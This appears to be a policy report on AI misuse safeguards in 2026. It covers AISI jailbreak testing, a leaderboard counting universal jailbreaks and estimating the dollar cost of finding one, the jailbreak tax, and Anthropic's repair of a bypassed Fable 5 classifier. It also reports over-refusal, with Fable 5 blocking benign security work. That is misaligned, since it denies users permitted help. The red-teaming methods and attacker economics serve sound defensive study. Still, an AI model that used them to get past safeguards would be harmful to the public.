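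Defenders in biology therefore have to start before the window opens. Toner thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to that point. A vaccine programme that starts now may be too late for today's models but ready for more capable ones in a few years. Developers can also try to lengthen the window, for example by leaving dangerous texts out of the training data of open-weight models.

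The case for safeguards in biology rests mostly on the harm they prevent while they last. That could be a great deal, since one attack could kill very many people. But their protection is unlikely to outlast the window by much, because nobody can detect the misuse of a model that people run on their own computers, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

### If nobody uses the time

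Critics can reasonably doubt that governments and companies will prepare, however much time they get. In June 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would greatly accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

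Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a dispute about this between Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and a critic named Papadatos. Delangue says that open models help defenders too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, but a hospital has far fewer AI experts than Hugging Face, so the hospital's experience is more relevant to most organisations.

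People who favour buying time can reply, in part, that an attack prevented during the window still counts, even if nobody prepares for the next one. Some useful measures are also quick and don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time, such as the stricter default settings, second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs for detecting intruders that Anthropic recommends. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing are a reason to pay for more people to write and test patches. They would justify giving up the safeguard only if its costs exceeded the harm it prevents in the meantime, and a later section compares the two in figures.

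The answer is weaker if AI moves very fast. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that several new threats may arrive at once, and is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. The safeguard can also hinder preparation if it keeps defenders from using the best models. About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview at first, while Anthropic speaks of millions of vulnerable organisations and developers. By October the company had merged its programmes into three levels of access so that more defenders could take part, but Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that fixing flaws remained the bottleneck.

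### Complacency

A visible safeguard might make people prepare less. If a hospital's managers hear that the most dangerous model is locked away, they may put off replacing their old software and waste the time the safeguard was meant to provide. Toner evidently worries about this, and tells readers that if the argument makes them think they can relax, she has written it badly.

Complacency would have to be severe to make a safeguard worse than none. If the safeguard works for six months and the managers start two months late, they still gain four months. They end up worse off only if they neglect things they would have done without the safeguard, or if they keep trusting it after it stops working.

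There is little direct evidence on whether people become complacent, but the events of April 2026 suggest they don't. AISI says that the jump in hacking ability that month, from Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model, prompted international warnings to act. Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos Preview also caused alarm, which some critics thought was excessive.

People may be more likely to relax later, if a feared capability spreads without obvious harm. In August, Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More than a month after the parameters came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become freely available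 in April.

A few weeks later, software companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to talk about a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view, but nervously, and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word for the upheaval ahead. The comparison with Mythos Preview was shaky in any case. If we count Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model matched the best closed models of about January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

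A quiet month after a release is therefore weak evidence that defenders can stop preparing. Developers and governments could reduce the risk of complacency by announcing how long they expect a safeguard to matter and revising that estimate as new models appear. AISI already publishes the kind of estimate they would need, at least for hacking. A hospital manager who hears that similar tools may be free in four to seven months can plan around that deadline.

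## How hard safeguards are to break, and what a break yields

A plan like the hospital manager's assumes that the safeguard will hold until the window closes. Whether it holds depends on how much work an attacker needs to break it, which researchers have measured in hours of expert time and in dollars. By both measures, the best safeguards have become much harder to break with known methods. But skilled testers still break them, and a successful jailbreak now gives an attacker more than it used to.

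### Hours of expert work

AISI testers have attacked the safeguards of most leading developers, with the companies' cooperation. They pose as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak, and AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long they take. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

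The two times measure different kinds of work, because the tester only had to find and apply a public attack against the earlier model but had to invent a new one against the later model. The earlier time leaves out the hours spent developing the public attack, so a fairer comparison might give a smaller increase. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) says that testers' methods get more sophisticated each time developers improve their defences. The later model therefore faced a better attacker, which would make the 40-fold figure too low. Expert time seems to be a rough metric, as Davies says.

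The 10-minute result also suggests that a fixed safeguard could lose its value abruptly. If someone published a jailbreak for the later model, the next attacker might need 10 minutes instead of seven hours.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This record is less damning than it sounds, because the testers are specialists who work with the companies' consent and don't have to worry about getting caught. But no developer can plan on a safeguard that experts can't break.

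### Why some safeguards hold longer than others

A single model can be much better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI gives two reasons for such differences: some monitoring systems cover only one category of misuse, and categories with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. AISI also found that, even within a protected category, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

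The time needed to break safeguards also varies between companies. Davies reports a range of about 30 minutes to about five hours for recent models. AISI thinks this mostly reflects how much effort each company has put into building and testing its defences, and which of its models it chooses to protect most.

In a public competition where people tried to make AI agents misbehave, more capable models were only slightly harder to fool on average. Some researchers had hoped that greater capability alone would make models more resistant. AISI, which ran the competition with the security company Gray Swan AI, compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the differences in resistance. The average improvement was tiny compared with the 40-fold change. AISI adds that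 a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that a weaker monitor does not. Ball and colleagues based their proof on the same kind of gap between a model and its monitor.

OpenAI's tests fit this explanation. The company ran one fixed set of jailbreaks against several of its models and recorded how often each model responded safely. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found it no more resistant to them. Astra came two months later and did far better.

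| Type of jailbreak | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques for the improved resistance to hacking jailbreaks. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that would be hard to explain by capability. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's scores may reflect a habit of refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones. Testing with a fixed set of known jailbreaks probably also makes newer models look more resistant than they are.

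### AISI's tests in 2026

The AISI results that became public in 2026 mostly concern hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those in which the model worked as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

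GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing attacks on them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

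The testers had help that real attackers don't get. They could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of the monitor that judged each conversation, and they could immediately see what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would have to guess all this and would presumably need longer, perhaps much longer. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a gap exists than of how quickly an attacker would find it.

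By September, outside testers were having less success. Four private testing companies attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the task. Before the July launch, equivalent tests had found problems that OpenAI needed to fix. OpenAI also retried older jailbreaks on Astra, and the hacking ones that testers had reported no longer produced working attacks. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and it added protections against them. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a break time from AISI, so it is hard to say whether the same experts would have needed more than a few hours to break Astra's safeguards.

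### The same attacks on four models

AISI's break times come from different attacks on different models, so they aren't a fair way to rank products. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on four companies' leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's announcement. They collected dozens of common jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester designed another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice.

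The researchers tried each attack on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried it on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one field.

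| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

Expertise made a big difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. Random and expert-guided attacks did best in the same fields, so the expert had mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

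These counts may be too low. Three automated graders decided whether each answer was harmful enough to count. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 90% would have scored only about 69% and failed the 75% test. To pass, a jailbreak would have needed a true success rate of about 98%. The graders probably made fewer mistakes on the clearest answers, so the undercount may be smaller than this. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

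They also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, with the same attacks. The expert-guided set included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5. A new version can evidently improve in one field without improving in the others.

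When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's own responses, the model was safe against only about 6% of high-risk biology jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attacked the product through OpenAI's programming interface, where other safeguards can also operate, and found no universal jailbreak in any field. The safeguards around the model probably provided most of the protection, though this evidence is only suggestive because the two teams used different attacks. That is encouraging for maintenance, because these safeguards are easier to update than the model itself.

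### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 in the table are what Timm and colleagues spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found in it. These averages can mislead, because 10 slight variations of one trick count as 10 jailbreaks, and an attacker may need only one. So they also estimated what a careful attacker with their tools would spend before finding the first.

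This attacker works through the possible attacks in random order. Each one gets a quick test on eight requests, and the attacker drops it if it works on fewer than four. The survivors go through a full test of 103 requests, counting the first eight. That is enough to have an 80% chance of confirming an attack that really works 85% of the time, with only a 5% risk of accepting one that works just 75% of the time. The expected cost is

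C = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × r

Here c is the average price of one request and s is the share of attacks that pass the quick test. V is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful attacks are all distinct and raises the estimate if they are near-copies of one another.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents and the pool holds 1,000 attacks. One in five passes the quick test, 20 pass both tests, and r is 1.5. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 requests per attack, which costs $1.35. Since one attack in 50 passes both tests, the search costs 50 × $1.35 = $67.50. Multiplying by r to correct for near-copies brings the total to about $101.

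Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs between $102 (for chemical weapons) and $206 (for hacking) on Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random attacks included no universal jailbreak for either model. Without the quick test, the chemical weapons jailbreak on Grok 4.5 would cost the attacker $719 instead of $102.

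When none of the attacks works, W is zero and the formula can't be used, so the researchers calculate a lower limit on the cost instead. If 0.3% of all possible attacks worked, the chance of 1,000 random ones all failing would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than about 0.3%, which gives an estimated cost of at least $14,200 to find a jailbreak. But their techniques can produce more than 100 million combinations, and if 0.3% of those worked, there would still be 300,000 jailbreaks to find.

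The $14,200 limit reflects the size of the test more than how hard Claude or GPT is to break, since the researchers give the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random nor the expert-guided attacks included a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, which casts doubt on the statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to get harmful information from that model in every field. The same announcement says that an attack on Grok 4.5 for hacking cost as little as $24, which is also an average. By the fuller estimates, breaking the two stronger models outside biology costs at least 24 to 139 times as much as breaking the two weaker ones.

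Dollar figures are a poor way to track a safeguard's strength over time. If a company halves the price of using its model, the estimated cost of a break also halves, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say that, for anyone without those tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't real prices.

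### Attacks that learn from failure

The most important limit of these tests is that none of the attacks adapted to its target. The researchers wrote each attack in advance and left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses, because running these on so many requests would have cost too much. Such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Automated attacks that adapt have beaten stronger classifiers, and they account for most of the remaining successes in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026).

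Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any field, but AISI's experts had broken an earlier version of its safeguards in six hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, that attack would have cost $6,000, well below $14,200. OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may account for some of the difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar record.

A clean result on the leaderboard therefore means that a model can withstand common attacks from people who don't learn from their failures. That protection is still valuable, because many attackers are probably like this. Two of the four models failed even this standard. Timm and colleagues point out that the defences those models needed were already public and in use at other companies.

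### What an attacker gets

Breaking a safeguard is only worthwhile to an attacker if the model then gives useful help. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in long, confusing instructions, which can make the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and it gave developers some reason to hope that a jailbroken model wouldn't be much help.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers measured the jailbreak tax on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, to questions from five scientific benchmarks, four of them on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried 10 ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The tax is the fall in the score divided by the normal score, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% has lost 25%.

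Jailbreaking lowered the benchmark scores of Haiku 4.5, a small model, by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, lost only 7.7% (7.1 points) when it used its maximum reasoning effort. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, did without a jailbreak.

The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at understanding disguised requests. Simple jailbreaks had little effect except on the smallest model, while complicated ones impaired weak models more than strong ones. Extra reasoning effort also helped, and Opus 4.6 was set to maximum effort for the 7.7% result, so the difference between the models does not fully explain the fall from 33.1%.

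Jailbreaks lowered models' performance more on tasks that needed reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that relied most on recalling facts and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. In an early experiment with an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. This somewhat supports the view that long attacks are harder to carry out with a jailbroken model. But the main results come from multiple-choice questions, which are a rough substitute for dangerous work in a laboratory.

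An average over 28 jailbreaks may also understate the danger, because an attacker can pick the best one. The strongest attack on Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off, and the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections. The jailbreak tax was close to zero, so stopping this attack depended on the safeguards.

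OpenAI hopes that narrower jailbreaks will still fail on long tasks. If each of 50 steps needs its own jailbreak and each attempt has a 90% chance of working, the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it at every step, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking those. Anthropic's researchers recommend that developers stop basing safety arguments on the assumption that jailbreaking makes a model much less capable. The evidence supports this recommendation, at least for the best jailbreaks on the best models.

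### Fewer breaks, more harm

If models become more capable faster than safeguards improve, total harm can rise while successful attacks become rarer. Suppose that 20 attackers a year break the safeguards on an older model. Each could do one unit of harm with the model's full help, but the jailbreak makes the model a third less capable. If harm falls in proportion, the total is about 13 units. A newer model has a better safeguard, and only two attackers a year get through. But each could do 20 units of harm with this model's full help, and the jailbreak reduces that by only 8%. The total is now about 37 units, nearly three times as much, although successful attacks have fallen by 90%.

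The newer safeguard is still far more valuable than the old one, because without it all 20 attackers might get the stronger model's help. But a developer who judges safety by the number of successful attacks would conclude that it was improving when it was getting worse. Closing each remaining gap also becomes more urgent.

The numbers in this example are invented, but models can clearly give more help than they used to. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan than those who had only the internet. Someone with a workable plan would still need materials and practical skill to make a weapon. Hacking has fewer such barriers, because the model may be able to carry out much of the attack itself.

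### Choosing the weakest model

Attackers can switch models, so what matters is the cost of breaking the cheapest one that can do the task. If only Fable 5 can do it, the attacker has to break Fable 5. If Grok 4.5 is good enough, the attacker may have to spend around $100 to $200, even if Anthropic makes its own safeguard 10 times stronger.

Improving the best safeguard therefore reduces only the harm that weaker models can't help with. Improving the worst one may protect more people, but the company responsible gets little credit when an attacker gives up, and rivals share the benefit. This is one argument for a common minimum standard like the one FAR.AI proposes.

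Differences between fields are harder for an attacker to exploit than differences between companies. Someone who wants help with a pathogen gains nothing from a model's weak protection against other kinds of harmful request. Biology was the field where random attacks failed against all four models on the leaderboard, so an attacker who relies on such methods may not find an easy target there.

Davies's talk describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a large set of harmful requests for their own tests. Closed models often refused to help rate the requests, so the researchers switched to other open-weight models, much as an attacker would.

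OpenAI gave its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts and strengthened those on Astra, its most capable model. This makes sense if the cheaper models can't give the most dangerous help, but the company has to check that each time it makes them more capable.

### Testing one safeguard over time

Critics say fixed safeguards become obsolete over time, but none of these tests followed one unchanged safeguard. AISI's 40-fold increase compares two different models. When OpenAI tried its old jailbreaks on Astra, it kept the attacks the same and changed the safeguard, whereas testing the critics' claim requires new attacks on an old safeguard. Its results are good evidence that repairs can last, but they don't show what would have happened without the repairs. Timm and colleagues also tested two different models, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and did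 so only two weeks apart.

The evidence suggests that safeguards can improve when a company keeps working on them. The two strongest performers in FAR.AI's tests came from companies that had been developing layered defences for more than a year. Testers at FAR.AI and elsewhere have found these defences much more robust than earlier versions. But despite this work, experts at AISI could still break OpenAI's defences against hacking within hours in the summer of 2026.

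To measure directly how safeguards age, a developer would have to keep a private copy of a model and its safeguards unchanged from launch. Every few months, new teams of similar skill would attack it with the tools and public knowledge available by then. Several teams would be better than one because the time to the first jailbreak depends partly on luck. Some teams could use only the tools available at launch, which would help separate the effect of better tools from that of new ideas.

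If the average time to a universal jailbreak fell at a steady rate from T₀ to T₁ over m months, it would halve every m × ln 2 / ln(T₀/T₁) months. For example, if it fell from 40 hours to 10 over six months, it would halve every three months. At that rate, it would drop below one hour about 10 months later, and the developer could plan a replacement before then. But one published jailbreak could suddenly cut the time to minutes, so the testers would also need to record when each attack became public.

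Developers have little commercial reason to keep an outdated system running so that people can attack it. But some safeguards stay fixed without any effort from developers. The guardrail models that Young tested are free to download, and a researcher who still has the same versions could attack them again with methods from late 2026.

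## How a broken safeguard was repaired: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night nobody could use it, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of its safeguards and the US government had intervened. Anthropic repaired the safeguard and made the model available again on 1 July. Developers seldom have to repair a safeguard this publicly, so the case helps show how long a repair takes and what trade-offs it involves, though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

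### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 was the first model as capable as Mythos Preview that Anthropic offered to everyone. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its hacking safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions on hacking, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

Classifiers flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copy of it. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to study new jailbreaks and spot attacks spread over many requests.

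Before launch, bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledged that AISI, in a brief first round of testing, had made progress towards one for long agent tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation and reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer agent work within days. The two accounts are consistent if that jailbreak was still too narrow to count as universal.

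### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told Trump administration officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

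Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that a caller at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. Anthropic kept the model running. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order under export controls, the rules that restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive American technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

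The government explained itself mainly through a social media post and unnamed officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration acted reluctantly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also recounts a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The report gave no evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

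Critics thought the order was disproportionate. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. That would be a serious side effect, because officials can't judge a safeguard's weaknesses if developers stop disclosing them.

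### How much the bypass exposed

Anthropic's defence rested largely on its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories:

- benign work, such as debugging or reading security logs
- low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can also find
- high-risk work that professionals do but attackers need too, such as breaking into a network to test it or writing an exploit (code that turns a flaw into an attack)
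- prohibited work, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a water supply

Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block all high-risk and prohibited work. No classifier can identify such work perfectly, so the company also let Fable 5 block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and requests that could really help an attacker start at 70. An attacker finds a disguise that takes 15 points off any score. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, a dangerous request that would normally score 80 scores 65 and gets through. If it blocks everything from 40 up, that request is still blocked, and the disguise lets through only requests that would normally score 40 to 54, all of them harmless. A disguise that took off 50 points would get dangerous requests past either setting. A wide margin between the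 blocking threshold and the dangerous scores can therefore make a small break harmless, but it protects much less against a large one.

Anthropic says the June bypass was minor. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

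Anthropic ran those tests itself, but one outside expert gave its account some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report.

Anthropic's first account was probably too mild, though. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor flaws that were already known and didn't mention the exploit code. The company acknowledged the code on 30 June, and in July it listed exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. By Anthropic's own categories, the bypass at least came close to the edge of the margin, although a short demonstration can be far from a usable weapon.

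The government had a better argument if it was worried that the technique could be extended. The underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, and officials couldn't know within a day whether a variation on the technique would unlock those abilities, so a short pause was defensible. A 90-minute deadline without details is harder to defend, if Anthropic's source described it accurately, because it gave the company little chance to check the claim before deciding.

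### What the repair achieved

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The repair therefore took at most 18 days. The technical work may have taken much less, because the same period included talks in Washington, government testing and promises about how Anthropic would handle future releases. The case is also weak evidence of how a repair would go while a model stays in use, because Fable 5 was off and nobody could use the bypass on it. If Anthropic had left the model running, as it wanted to, attackers could have kept using the bypass until the new classifier was ready.

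Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield some information but not enough to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the 99% figure, but Anthropic remains the only source for it. Because a persistent attacker could still get through occasionally, the claim that successful attempts yield too little to help an attacker matters more than the 99% figure, but it is also harder for outsiders to check.

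The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report. When OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI had found in GPT-5.6, AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones, and the same may be true of Fable 5. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials were satisfied, but the promises they had obtained may also have influenced them.

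### The cost of caution and the cost of a public break

Security professionals were complaining about the safeguards even before the repair made them stricter. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even slightly related to hacking, including a request to read a blog post. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that simply asking the model to write secure code set off the safeguards. The new classifier then flagged harmless coding and debugging even more often, though Anthropic did not say by how much.

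Almost everyone who triggers a safeguard like this is harmless. Suppose that one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that the classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions, the upper limit of Anthropic's launch figure. In a million sessions, they would interrupt 50,000, of which at most 100 would come from attackers. Harmless users who were interrupted would usually lose little, since Opus 4.8 would still answer them. But a security engineer who chose Fable 5 for its ability might get the weaker model's answers all day.

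Anthropic accepted this drawback to release the model sooner. The company estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The decision seems reasonable for most users, who rarely ask about hacking or viruses, but it put nearly all of the burden on the few who do.

The shutdown affected many more people. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access to it for more than two weeks. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that infrastructure under someone else's control can be unplugged. Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to help them fix software.

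No public account identifies anyone harmed by the bypass itself, so nearly all of the known damage came from the response to it. The amount of damage depended on what the bypass exposed, but also on who found it, whom they told, and how the government and the company dealt with each other. A developer that expects only minor bypasses should therefore still allow for one that leads to a lot of damage.

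### Better aim in biology

After the repair, Anthropic began to relax the safeguards, starting with biology. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards had blocked almost all biology questions because harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier that blocked every question about such toxins would also block research on medicines like captopril.

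In its 7 August update, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that the safeguard blocked. Fable 5 would now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. It would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) stressed both the loosening and the remaining limits.

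Anthropic described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match if nearly all fallbacks had come from such questions. Otherwise, the September version describes a narrower gain.

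The change in biology still seems to come mostly from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic had never considered a question about a blood test dangerous, and had blocked it only because the first classifier couldn't reliably tell it from a dangerous one. Retraining let the company block fewer harmless questions while keeping the riskier subjects behind the safeguard. Outsiders would need to see how often the old and new classifiers caught dangerous requests to be sure that the new one didn't miss more of them.

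### A line withdrawn in hacking

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and its changes to the hacking safeguards are harder to classify. Anthropic said the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because people could now use the model to find software flaws. Later in the announcement, it described this as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. An intervention can be a correct block or a mistaken one, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

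Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times over some period, and 40 of those interventions were responses to attempts to find flaws. If Anthropic simply allows flaw-finding, interventions fall to 60 without any improvement in the classifier. If a more accurate classifier then reduces them to 40, it has removed a third of the remaining interventions, although the total has fallen by 60%. Anthropic hasn't published the real split. The July repair had also increased false positives, so part of the later fall may only have reversed that increase.

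| Type of request | Fable 5 after the repair | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing secure code, fixing known flaws | Allowed, with many mistaken blocks | Allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Finding flaws in source code that other models can also find | Allowed in principle, but often blocked as part of the margin | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in source code that other models miss | Blocked | Allowed |
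| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writing exploits, testing networks by breaking in | Blocked | Blocked |

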